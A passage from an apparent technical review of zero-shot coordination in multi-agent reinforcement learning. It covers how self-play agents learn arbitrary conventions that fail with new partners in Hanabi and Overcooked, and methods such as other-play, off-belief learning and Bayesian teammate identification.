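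Nothing in the rules connects the light with either animal. But suppose Alice's policy starts out almost random and happens to turn the light on for 60% of cats and 40% of dogs. The light is then an incidental cue. If Bob guesses "cat" when it is on and "dog" when it is off, he is right 60% of the time and the pair averages 2 points. That is better than declining, so training makes Bob guess this way more often.

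Alice now earns more by turning the light on for cats than for dogs, so training strengthens her original lean. This makes the light more reliable, which gives Bob more reason to follow it. This continues until Alice turns the light on for every cat and no dogs, and the pair scores 10 every time. If Alice had started with a slight lean the other way, the same steps would have led to the opposite code.

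Hu and colleagues attribute the conventions of self-play to agents adapting to their partners' random biases. They trained ten Alice-Bob pairs separately and then matched each Alice with each Bob. About half the combinations scored 10, and the others scored −10 because Alice and Bob had learned opposite codes.

If a new partner shares Alice's code with probability $p$, using the light earns on average

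$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

This beats the safe 5 points only when $p$ is above 0.75. If both codes are equally common, $p$ is 0.5 and using the light earns nothing on average. Even a popular code may not be enough, because if a share $q$ of all pairs use the same code, two strangers match with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which exceeds 0.75 only when $q$ is above about 0.85. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats removing the wall as the best strategy for strangers.

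The same reasoning applies to other cues. Let $M$ be the reward when the agent reads the cue correctly, $W$ the reward when it misreads it, and $F$ the reward from the best plan that ignores it. Following the cue pays when

$$p>\frac{F-W}{M-W}$$

A task-driven cue has a high $p$ with any competent partner. An arbitrary cue can still be worth following if misreading it costs little.

Self-play does not reveal the danger, because $p$ is effectively 1 once the partners have settled on a code. This does not matter in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a certain payoff against any opponent, as MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. MacQueen and Wright define a strategy's vulnerability as its payoff with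 its training partners minus its worst payoff with a given set of new ones. If Alice uses the light and might meet a Bob with either code, her strategy's vulnerability is 10 − (−10) = 20 points.

### When separately trained agents meet

Bard and colleagues found that agents trained to play Hanabi can fail with new partners. They trained 50 two-player agents separately with an actor-critic method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and selected the best ten. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. When the researchers paired these agents with each other, scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored almost zero with every other agent. A team that loses all three lives scores zero, which makes the drop look larger.

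The agents had learned conflicting codes. One used colour hints to indicate that its partner could probably discard their fourth card. Another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Rank hints also referred to different positions in the hand, depending on the agent.

Separate training runs do not always diverge like this. Bard and colleagues also trained agents with Rainbow, a method that learns to estimate the value of each action, and these agents converged on nearly the same strategy. They mostly hinted ranks, typically to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable. The researchers suggest that the agents converged partly because they remembered only the last action, which left fewer possible codes.

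Self-play often produces incompatible conventions, but other details of training can prevent much of this. In Hu and colleagues' Other-Play experiments, the self-play agents' average cross-play score rose from 2.5 to 17.7 when they also had to predict whether their own cards were playable, while their self-play score stayed at about 24. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly perfect cross-play in Hanabi from ordinary self-play in which agents had an unusually strong incentive to vary their actions during training.

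Most of these tests pair agents that differ only in their random seed, whereas real strangers would probably also run on different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) also varied the implementation in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. They found that testing across seeds was a reasonable substitute for this more thorough test, but their result covers only one algorithm, Other-Play.

### Predicting failure from differences between policies

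If agents fail together because they have learned different habits, pairs whose habits differ more should score lower. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, tested this with 30 Hanabi agents trained by three methods. They let an agent with policy $\pi$ play with a new partner $\pi_o$. At each of the new partner's turns, they checked whether the agent's training partner $\pi_p$ would have chosen the same action:

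$$S=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,\pi_o)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi_o(\tau)=\pi_p(\tau)\}\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the history that the partner has seen, and $S$ is the share of turns on which the two agree. Across 900 pairings, the correlation between $S$ and the score ranged from 0.874 to 0.905, depending on the training method. Pairings of each agent with itself probably raise the correlation a little, because $S$ is 1 and the score is high in those cases.

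Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation*, compared the choices of 11 Rainbow agents in about 86,000 game states. The more two agents differed, the lower they scored together, with a correlation of −0.978. One unusual agent may account for much of this correlation. It scored 19.6 with itself but failed with all the others, while most of the remaining pairs scored above 10.

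The correlation weakened to −0.554 when Jeon and Kim paired the Rainbow agents with six programmed ones. No such pair averaged more than 8 points, and the researchers think the narrow range of scores weakened the correlation. The programmed agents did much better with each other. One pair averaged 16.6 points, compared with 15.9 and 16.7 for the two agents in self-play. These two had never trained together, but their programmers had given them several of the same rules.

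Neither measure identifies which cue caused the failure. Two agents could play well together despite differing on hundreds of harmless discards, while a disagreement only about what a "3" means could make them lose most games. A partner with different habits also creates situations the agent has never practised, so the agent might fail without misreading anything.

### Misread cues or unfamiliar situations?

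Scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines compatible conventions as those that let partners score well together. By that definition, a cook that freezes because a plate is on an unfamiliar counter has an incompatible convention, even though it might have no convention about plates at all. Fukushima and Puphal likewise conclude from a lower score after a change of partner that a convention existed, though not what it was.

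Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) played with publicly available Overcooked agents and report similar behaviour in their paper *OvercookedV2*. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or repeatedly put down and picked up the same onion. The agents could do everything needed to make more soup, but apparently had not encountered the kitchen arranged this way.

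To show that unfamiliarity alone can cause failure, Gessler and colleagues changed Cat and Dog so that Alice could not use a code. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. The bulb's number is odd for one pet and even for the other, whichever button Alice presses. Agents from ten pairs trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice usually lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

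The researchers then tested this explanation in the five original Overcooked kitchens. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten with a wider range of starting states. To find these states, they paired these agents with each other, recorded the games and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued training with a copy of itself, starting its episodes from the saved states. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training. The agents therefore practised in situations that other agents had created, but never learned from playing with each other.

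| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens already had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play. In the other three, the added states removed about 87% of the gap (Forced Coordination), 58% (Counter Circuit) and 40% (Coordination Ring). Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the cross-play failure in Overcooked, and that the original game is a poor test of coordination with strangers.

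The conclusion is stronger for some kitchens than for others. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores doubled, but a gap of 71 points remained. All ten agents also drew their starting states from the same pool, which may have steered them towards similar strategies as well as broadening their experience. The two explanations can also overlap, because a difference in conventions can lead an agent into unfamiliar states. Gessler and colleagues think this happens in Coordination Ring when an agent trained on one of two equally good strategies is paired with a partner that follows the other.

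### What OvercookedV2 changed

Gessler and colleagues designed a new version of the game in which agents have to inform each other. Each cook sees only nearby squares, and there are several possible recipes. In the new test kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe to make. The researchers created three kinds of kitchen, each in two sizes:

- **Grounded Coordination.** The informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, at a cost. This is a longer version of Cat and Dog, with the button in place of the wall.
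- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** There is no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. They can use this to work out a code as they play.
- **Demo Cook.** There is neither a button nor feedback, but the informed cook's choice of ingredient for the pot gives away the recipe.

This time, practice in unfamiliar states was not enough. Scores can be negative because mistakes cost points.

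| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Added states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 |

Gessler and colleagues concluded from recordings of the games that agents trained in self-play had learned arbitrary codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. These agents often stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup when they played with a new partner.

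Coordination with new partners is possible in these kitchens. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, language models were instructed to write policies, as computer code, that would work with independently written partners, but they tested the policies only in self-play. When policies from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 were paired, their average scores ranged from 130 to 218 points across the six kitchens. Agents from ordinary self-play had averaged between −81 and 40.

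### Do task-driven cues fail too?

The Demo Cook results suggest that strangers may read a partly task-driven cue more easily than an onion on the middle counter. An ingredient in the pot is such a cue, since a cook who knows the recipe has to add the right ingredients to make the soup. The Demo Cook kitchens were the only ones where ordinary self-play agents had positive cross-play scores, and in the simple version the added states raised the average to 112. However, the scores were still well below self-play, and the kitchens differ in other ways.

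The evidence is weaker still for facing direction. Cross-play in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages was almost as good as self-play. Facing direction may have meant the same thing to new partners in those layouts, or the cooks may have coordinated without it. Grupen's experiments showed that cooks relied on their partner's facing direction, but only with partners they had trained with.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar result in driving, where agents from five separate self-play runs did about as well together as with copies of themselves. Road layouts and the physics of cars may leave little room for private codes. This test did not isolate any one cue either.

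Movement can also involve conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn through self-play to swerve either left or right to avoid each other. This works only if both robots have learned the same rule, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time when they meet. A robot that waited to see which way the other was turning could still avoid it, because the start of a turn shows where any robot is heading.

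### Linking one cue to one failure

Only a few results connect a failure with a specific cue. In the Hanabi pairing where the same hint meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second" to the other, Hu and colleagues worked out the two meanings from how each agent responded to hints in self-play. They did not change the hint to see whether the pair's score would recover.

A comparison in Hu and colleagues' later paper comes closer. Agents trained with Other-Play, most of them rank-based, averaged 21.8 points with each other but only 4.1 with the agent rewarded for colour hints. The extra reward targeted one habit, so the mismatch between rank and colour is a likely cause of the low score, but the colour-based agent may also have developed other unusual habits during training. In Fukushima and Puphal's experiments, a level-5 agent's plays after colour hints also failed more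 often with a level-1 partner, but this does not show how much of the team's score depended on the cue.

Researchers could test directly whether mismatched codes cause the failure by translating one partner's cue into the other's code. In Cat and Dog, they could take a pair with opposite codes and reverse the light before Bob sees it. If the score rose from −10 to 10, the mismatch alone would explain the failure. None of the studies described here includes such a test on a failing pair in a full game.

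### Losing a cue does not always hurt

The Hanabi masking experiments showed that an agent can rely on a cue and still lose little without it. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained blind did almost as well in its Prediction Game as agents that could see.

Losing the cue can even help when partners interpret it differently. In Cat and Dog, an Alice and a Bob with opposite codes for the light lose 10 points in every game. If Bob could not see the light, they would break even on average when he guessed at random and earn 0.5 points when he declined to guess.

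## Can agents be trained not to depend on arbitrary cues?

Alice and Bob could avoid a mismatch by not basing their plans on the light, but self-play gives them no reason to. Several training methods try to give agents a reason. Other-play scrambles arbitrary labels so that a code built on them stops working, and off-belief learning trains agents to interpret past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them. Other methods vary the partner or the surroundings so that habits become unreliable.

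### Relabelling the game at random

Some parts of a game are interchangeable. In the lever game, the nine levers worth 1 point could swap places without changing the rules or the rewards. Hu and colleagues call such a swap a symmetry. Their method, other-play, looks for the policy that scores best when a random symmetry has changed the partner's labels:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

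Here $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode, and the rest works like self-play.

Suppose a pair has settled on the fourth lever. After relabelling, the partner's "fourth lever" is equally likely to be any of the nine interchangeable levers, so the pair matches one time in nine and averages 0.11 points. Relabelling doesn't affect the lever worth 0.9 because no other lever is equivalent to it, so training leads both agents to choose it.

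In Cat and Dog, relabelling swaps the labels of the two animals for one player. If Alice and Bob use the light as a code, the swap makes Bob's guess wrong half the time, so they earn nothing on average. Removing the wall still earns 5 points, because Bob sees the animal and names it under the same label.

In Hanabi, the colours can be randomly renamed for each player, with hints translated to match. A colour hint still points to the same cards, but "red" can't be a private code for "play your newest card" if the partner may receive it as "blue".

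Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method. Other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.5 to 15.3. For agents that also had to predict whether their own cards were playable, it raised the score from 17.7 to 22.1. The agents' scores with their own partners (self-play) stayed at about 24.

However, relabelling the colours does not prevent agents from learning a code that treats all colours alike. One agent trained with other-play used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the most compatible agent in its group. The method also requires designers to know the game's symmetries in advance, which may be difficult in tasks less orderly than a card game.

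Training on relabelled games encourages an agent to treat the colours alike but does not guarantee it. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build the guarantee into the network. They rename the colours in the input $x$, run an ordinary network $\psi$, translate its output back, and average over the renamings in a set $G$:

$$S(\psi)(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}K_g^{-1}\,\psi(L_g x)$$

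$L_g$ applies the renaming $g$ to the input, and $K_g^{-1}$ undoes it in the output. Hanabi has 120 possible renamings, and running the network for all of them takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used sets of five or ten.

The averaging also works on agents after training. With ten renamings, it raised the cross-play score of the other-play agents from 15.3 to 16.5, which suggests that other-play had not made them treat the colours fully alike. It raised the score of the original self-play agents only from 2.5 to 3.6. If an agent behaves very differently under each renaming, the average can be close to random play. The agent that uses every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" would keep its code, because it already treats every colour the same.

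### Ties that relabelling cannot break

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method designers can agree on if they share no labels. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* formalizes this setting. Each designer receives the same game under random labels, trains a pair of agents on it and keeps one. The agents they keep then play the original game together. The paper shows that other-play is optimal here only if its best policies are compatible with each other, which they sometimes are not.

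The counterexample has two levers and two rounds. The agents gain a point when they pull the same lever and lose a point when they don't, and each sees what the other pulled in the first round. With no labels to go by, they have to guess in the first round. If they match, the levers are no longer interchangeable, because one is now the lever that both agents pulled.

The agents can then both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan averages 0.5 points, because it always earns a point in the half of games where the first guesses match, and everything else averages zero. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they lose a point when the first guesses match, and average −0.5. The two plans score equally under other-play, and different training runs produced different ones.

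The paper's remedy is to train several pairs and let a fixed function choose among them. In its experiments, the function is a neural network with random weights that every designer generates from the same seed. With 32 candidates, separately trained agents came close to the best possible score. But a shared random seed is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. The paper therefore proposes letting designers share general ideas about training but not seeds, parameters or code.

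Wolski and colleagues tested whether other-play still works when agents are trained with different code. They made 22 versions by varying details such as network type, number of layers and learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. They kept the 11 versions that performed adequately in self-play. In the Yokai Learning Environment, a recent alternative to Hanabi, agents averaged 4.89 points when paired with agents from the same version and 4.85 when paired with agents from different versions. This is encouraging, but one team chose all the variations, and independent teams' code might differ in ways that team did not consider.

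### Reading past actions as if another policy chose them

Off-belief learning does not need a list of symmetries. Hu and colleagues start with a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random, and train a new policy $\pi_1$. The new agent assumes that everyone followed $\pi_0$ up to now and that everyone will follow $\pi_1$ from now on. It values an action $a$ as

$$Q(a\mid\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(\tau,a)+V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big]$$

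Here $\tau^i$ is what the agent has seen, and $\tau$ is a complete history, including the hidden facts. $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$ gives the probability of each complete history if all past actions had come from $\pi_0$. $R$ is the immediate reward, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the value of continuing with $\pi_1$.

Since the past actions actually came from $\pi_1$, the researchers have to construct the histories that the formula calls for. In Hanabi, they train a second network to predict a player's hand from games played by $\pi_0$. Whenever the new agent takes a turn in training, this network draws a fictitious hand that fits what the agent has seen. The computer simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply with that hand, and the agent learns from the simulated outcome, while the real game continues with the real cards.

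In Cat and Dog, this stops a code from forming. Suppose Alice happens to turn the light on more often for cats. When Bob sees the light, his training samples the animal as if Alice had acted at random, so half the samples are dogs. Guessing earns zero on average and declining earns 0.5, so Bob learns to decline. Alice then does best by removing the wall, which still lets Bob learn which animal it is. All ten separately trained pairs learned this plan, and every combination of their agents scored 5.

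If $\pi_0$ is random, the resulting policy is grounded, because a random player's choice of hint gives no information beyond the hint's literal content. The agent can still learn to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on that content.

Each later level repeats the procedure, using the policy from the level below as $\pi_0$. Second-level agents therefore assume that past hints came from a player who tries to share useful facts.

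Hu and colleagues prove that each level has exactly one solution for a given $\pi_0$. The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$, where $T$ is a positive constant, so equally good actions get equal probability and training need not choose between them arbitrarily. On the last turn, the values depend only on the rules and on the fixed beliefs about the past, so the policy for that turn is unique. That policy determines the values on the turn before, which makes the policy there unique too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. In self-play, by contrast, Bob's beliefs depend on Alice's policy, which depends on Bob's.

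The proof covers games in which players take turns. If two players act at once and earn a point for matching, off-belief learning reduces to self-play and could settle on either choice. Designers can treat simultaneous moves as a sequence in which the second player can't see the first player's move, but the order they choose may change the result. This matters for Overcooked, where both cooks move at once. In practice, training is also imperfect. Separate runs began to diverge at higher levels in Cat and Dog because some situations occurred too rarely for the agents to learn them well.

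### Building up from a random partner

In K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, each level learns the best response to the level below. It also starts from a random player, but it expects the partner to keep playing at the lower level. A first-level Hanabi agent therefore has little reason to give hints, since a random partner will not use them. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) report that such agents averaged about 4 points when paired with copies of themselves.

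Higher-level agents do much better, but how well they play with partners they haven't trained with depends on how they were trained. When Cui and colleagues finished training each level before starting the next, a fifth-level agent averaged 22.8 points with the fourth-level agent it had trained with, but 17.0 with fourth-level agents from other runs. The team lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the original partner and about 20% of games with the others.

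Training all the levels at once nearly removed this gap. The fifth-level agents averaged 23.5 points with their training partners and 23.2 with the equivalent agents from other runs. Cross-play between fifth-level agents rose from 17.2 to 22.1.

The researchers think the level above cannot rely on the habits of the level below because the level below keeps changing during training. To support this, they trained a model to guess hidden cards from the actions of first-level agents. Its error was higher when the actions came from snapshots taken throughout training (1.70) than when they all came from the finished agent (1.58). They also trained one more agent to partner with the whole hierarchy, mostly with its top two levels, and this agent scored 23.3 in cross-play.

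### What an agent gives up by ignoring conventions

An unfamiliar code cannot mislead a grounded agent, but the agent also misses information that its partner's choices reveal. Average Hanabi scores from Hu et al. and Cui et al. show both effects. The columns give each agent's score with a copy of itself, with an agent from another run of the same method, and with three outside partners. One of these partners indicates playable cards mainly by naming their rank, another mainly by naming their colour, and the third imitates recorded human play.

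| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank-based partner | Colour-based partner | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |
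| K-level, partner for all levels | 23.4 | 23.3 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 16.6 |

In self-play, the grounded level 1 agent scores 3.2 points lower than the level 4 agent, but it plays much better than ordinary self-play agents with partners it wasn't trained with. This second comparison is not exact because the ordinary self-play agents used different networks. The other-play agent does well with the rank-based partner because that partner was also trained with other-play.

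Relying only on a hint's literal content is still not the best way to play with strangers. Level 2 does better than level 1 with every partner in the table, probably because level 2 agents have learned to expect hints about useful cards, and even unfamiliar partners with quite different codes tend to give them.

Agents at level 4 make further inferences that are more specialised. They score 3 points more than level 2 agents with the colour-based partner, but 1.5 points less with the rank-based one. This fits their tendency to treat a colour hint as an instruction to play. The best level therefore depends on the likely partner. In three-player games with the human imitator, level 2 was the best of the off-belief agents.

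The K-level agent in the last row does about equally well with the rank-based and colour-based partners. It trained with players at several stages of sophistication, which may have taught it to cope with different styles.

### Training with many partners

Other researchers rely mainly on training with varied partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced a popular version called fictitious co-play. The researchers train several agents separately in self-play and save frozen copies of each from early, middle and late in training. They then train a new agent with partners drawn from this collection. The early copies serve as less skilled partners, and agents from separate runs have different habits.

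Training an agent with many partners lowers its reward for relying on a convention that only some of them share, but it can still learn conventions. In Cat and Dog, whether Alice learns to ignore the two codes depends on how common each one is among the Bobs she trains with. She learns to remove the wall if the codes are equally common, but if nine in ten Bobs share a code, she learns that code.

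The lever game shows a limitation of training with a population of self-play partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* points out that these partners never choose the 0.9 lever, so the best response to them is to pick at random among the other nine. Two agents trained this way would do no better together than two strangers who guess. Hu and colleagues also trained with a population in Hanabi and did not achieve good cross-play.

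Later methods try to make the partners more varied. Maximum entropy population-based training, for example, gives them extra reward for actions that the population rarely takes. The new agent then practises most with the partners it finds hardest to work with.

A set of partners can be more varied on average and still include near-duplicates. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* compares how partners act in the same kitchen states, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour. The average difference was slightly higher for maximum entropy training (0.34) than for fictitious co-play (0.31). But in Forced Coordination, the two most similar partners from maximum entropy training differed by only 0.005.

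### Training in many environments

Changing the environment can also make a habit useless. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, illustrate this with two agents that must go to different green squares on a grid. On a fixed map, agents trained through self-play can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and agents in another run may learn the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change in every episode, a rule tied to one place stops working.

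Jha and colleagues trained agents in self-play on such changing maps and tested them with new partners on the original map, which they had left out of training. The agents scored 0.93, close to the 0.96 an agent would earn by always responding correctly to its partner. Agents trained by fictitious co-play on the fixed map could adapt to new partners there but failed when the squares moved.

The researchers then built a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable Overcooked kitchens. Agents trained across these kitchens had higher cross-play scores on the five standard layouts, which they had never seen, than agents trained on each layout by self-play or fictitious co-play. In 100 other new kitchens, the agents trained by fictitious co-play on a single layout scored zero.

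These results suggest that agents that seem to depend on a particular partner are partly depending on a particular kitchen. For example, an agent that has learned to use the left pot will have trouble with any partner who is already using it. But some arbitrary rules work in every kitchen, such as "always rotate clockwise." Jha and colleagues note that separate runs might all happen to learn this rule, which would inflate cross-play scores. They therefore also paired agents trained by different methods, and those trained across many kitchens still did well.

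A newer experiment gave clearer signs that conventions can survive changes of environment. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a foraging game with two goals, in which two agents must both stand on the same goal. Agents trained in self-play with changing goal locations coped well with new locations but did worse with new partners. They may have learned rules such as "take the upper goal", which work for almost any pair of locations but only with a partner who follows the same rule.

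The paper's method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, combines both kinds of variety. The researchers first train a population of self-play agents across many kitchens, then train a new agent with frozen copies of them, again across many kitchens. The partners keep their different habits. For example, in one corner of Coordination Ring, some carry an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise.

Jha and colleagues had earlier tried making one partner act partly at random while also varying the kitchens, but this mostly failed. The average score on the standard layouts fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the extra noise required larger networks and longer training.

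The newer method also trains the agent to predict the next state of the game. The partner's action affects that state, so to predict it accurately the agent needs some expectation of what the partner will do. Removing the prediction task lowered cross-play scores. With it, the agents did better than all the alternatives tested, on the five standard layouts and in 100 new kitchens. In the foraging game, when both the partner and the locations were new, they scored about twice as much as agents trained only with varied locations.

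The researchers also checked whether the agent's predictions got its partner's next movement (up, down, left, right or none) right. Their accuracy was well above chance for both artificial and human partners. But a partner's next step is often predictable from the state of the kitchen alone, so the test does not show how much the agent relied on its partner's habits, or which visible cue it used.

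### When the agents see different games

All these methods normally assume that both agents know the exact game they are playing. But two firms might train their robots in slightly different simulators. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) study this problem using a game with three levers whose values vary. Each agent sees its own inaccurate version of the values, and the pair loses 2 points if they choose different levers.

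The researchers treat the true game as a hidden fact and each agent's inaccurate version of it as a private observation. The agents then share knowledge of a larger game that includes this uncertainty, so methods such as other-play apply again.

In a 16-round version, each agent can see its partner's previous choice. Agents trained with one fixed level of error did well with partners who had the same level, but if one agent saw the true values and its partner saw inaccurate ones, the pair did no better than two badly informed agents. Agents trained with many levels of error did about as well as if both had seen the true values.

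The less informed agent presumably learned to follow its partner's choices. Those choices are a task-driven cue because a well-informed partner has reason to pick a valuable lever, no matter who trained that partner. But the pair gained little when only one agent had trained with many levels of error, so a designer who prepares for such differences may see little benefit unless the partner's designer does the same.

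## How do agents built for unfamiliar teammates identify them from behaviour?

In many ad hoc teamwork methods, designers build in a model of the teammate, and the agent fills it in from the teammate's behaviour during play. Training with varied partners may or may not produce such a model, since an agent trained that way can cope with a stranger without working out what the stranger is like.

### Comparing a teammate with known types

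The classic method starts with a library of known teammates, called types. For each type $k$, the agent has a policy $\pi_k(a\mid s)$, which gives the probability that such a teammate takes action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a best response, a policy trained to work well with that type. The agent gives each type a starting probability $p_0(k)$ and applies Bayes' rule after every action it observes:

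$$p_{t+1}(k)=\frac{\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\,p_t(k)}{\sum_j \pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)\,p_t(j)}$$

Once an agent has estimated the probability of each teammate type, it can follow the best response to the most likely type or mix the best responses according to those probabilities. *ReCollab* (2025) keeps the library of best responses but uses a language model to identify the teammate's type.

Suppose a kitchen agent has models of two types of teammate. A server steps towards the dishes with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.3 and steps towards the onions with probability 0.1. For an ingredient cook, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. For simplicity, these probabilities are fixed, and the agent initially assigns each type a probability of 0.5.

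| Observed move | Probability for a server | Probability for an ingredient cook | Agent's belief that the teammate is a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Steps towards the dishes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Waits | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Steps towards the dishes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.96 |

The wait is as strong a sign that the partner is a server as a step towards the dishes, because servers are three times as likely to do either. Bayes' rule gives the same update whether servers wait because the soup has to finish cooking, which would apply to any server, or because the servers in the library just have a habit of waiting.

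Suppose the real teammate is a beginner who waits 80% of the time and otherwise steps in either direction equally often. If the beginner waits three times in a row, the agent again becomes 96% sure that its teammate is a server. In a longer game, the odds it gives to a server would roughly double with each move. The agent would keep fetching onions and leave the finished soup to a teammate who rarely serves it.

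The agent becomes so confident because the update only compares the types with each other. A server would wait three times in a row only 2.7% of the time, so that type fits poorly, but an ingredient cook would do so only 0.1% of the time. An agent could detect the problem by also checking how well its favoured type predicts the teammate's moves.

In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2025), an agent in a simulated household predicts a teammate's next action with small decision trees. Their inputs include the teammate's position, orientation, last two actions and the objects it is holding. The first trees are trained on 1,000 examples of a few hand-coded behaviours, and the agent revises them if their predictions keep failing.

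Without these predictions, the team needed about 10% more steps, and the agent often went for the same object as its teammate, a programmed stand-in for a person. This comparison removes all the cues at once, so it does not show whether orientation mattered more than position or how much the revisions helped.

### When the teammate's actions are hidden

Many methods assume that the agent can see everything its teammates do. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, compare earlier methods by what the agent observes while it plays:

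| Method | Sees the full state? | Sees teammates' actions? |
|---|---|---|
| PLASTIC | Yes | Yes |
| BOPA | Yes | No |
| PO-GPL | No | Yes |
| ATPO | No | No |
| RecBayes | No | No |

PLASTIC learns models of its teammates by watching their actions, and learns how to play with them by trial and error. BOPA instead estimates how likely each type of teammate was to produce the latest change in the state. The change often reveals the teammate's action, since a cook who steps left ends up one square to the left. But some actions, such as waiting or trying to take something from an empty counter, leave the kitchen unchanged, so they can't be told apart this way.

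With a partial view, the agent has to consider several possible states as well as several types. ATPO, the method in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, updates its beliefs by

$$p_{t+1}(k)\propto p_t(k)\sum_{x,y} b^k_t(x)\,P_k(y\mid x,a_t)\,O_k(z_{t+1}\mid y,a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's own action, and $b^k_t(x)$ is the probability of state $x$ if the teammate is of type $k$. $P_k$ gives the probability that the next state is $y$, given how that type behaves, and $O_k$ gives the probability that the agent then observes $z_{t+1}$. A type gains probability if the new observation was likely under that type.

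A test in Overcooked compared ATPO, which does not see its teammate's actions, with an agent that does. There were six types of teammate, and the whole kitchen was visible. ATPO identified the type within 10 of the 75 timesteps on average. The agent that saw actions was slightly more certain, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both made about as many soups as an agent that knew the type from the start.

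This was an easy case because the visible state reveals most actions. One type also always stood in the upper cell and another in the lower, so their position alone was almost enough to identify them.

ATPO also played a pursuit game in which its view became less reliable with distance. Its uncertainty about the teammate's style fell slowly, yet it caught the prey almost as quickly as an agent told the teammate's style, perhaps because similar actions worked with every style.

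ATPO needs experts to write down the probabilities for every state, which limits it to small environments. RecBayes uses a recurrent network instead. The agent first plays with each known team, recording only its own actions and limited observations. The network learns to identify the team from these records, and the agent uses the network's probabilities to mix its best responses to the known teams.

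Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in a foraging game and a predator-prey game, where it could observe only the 5×5 block of squares around it. In some tests, it was not given the team's strategy, such as whether members always headed for the nearest target. In others, it was not given the team's convention for which compass direction each member used to approach a target.

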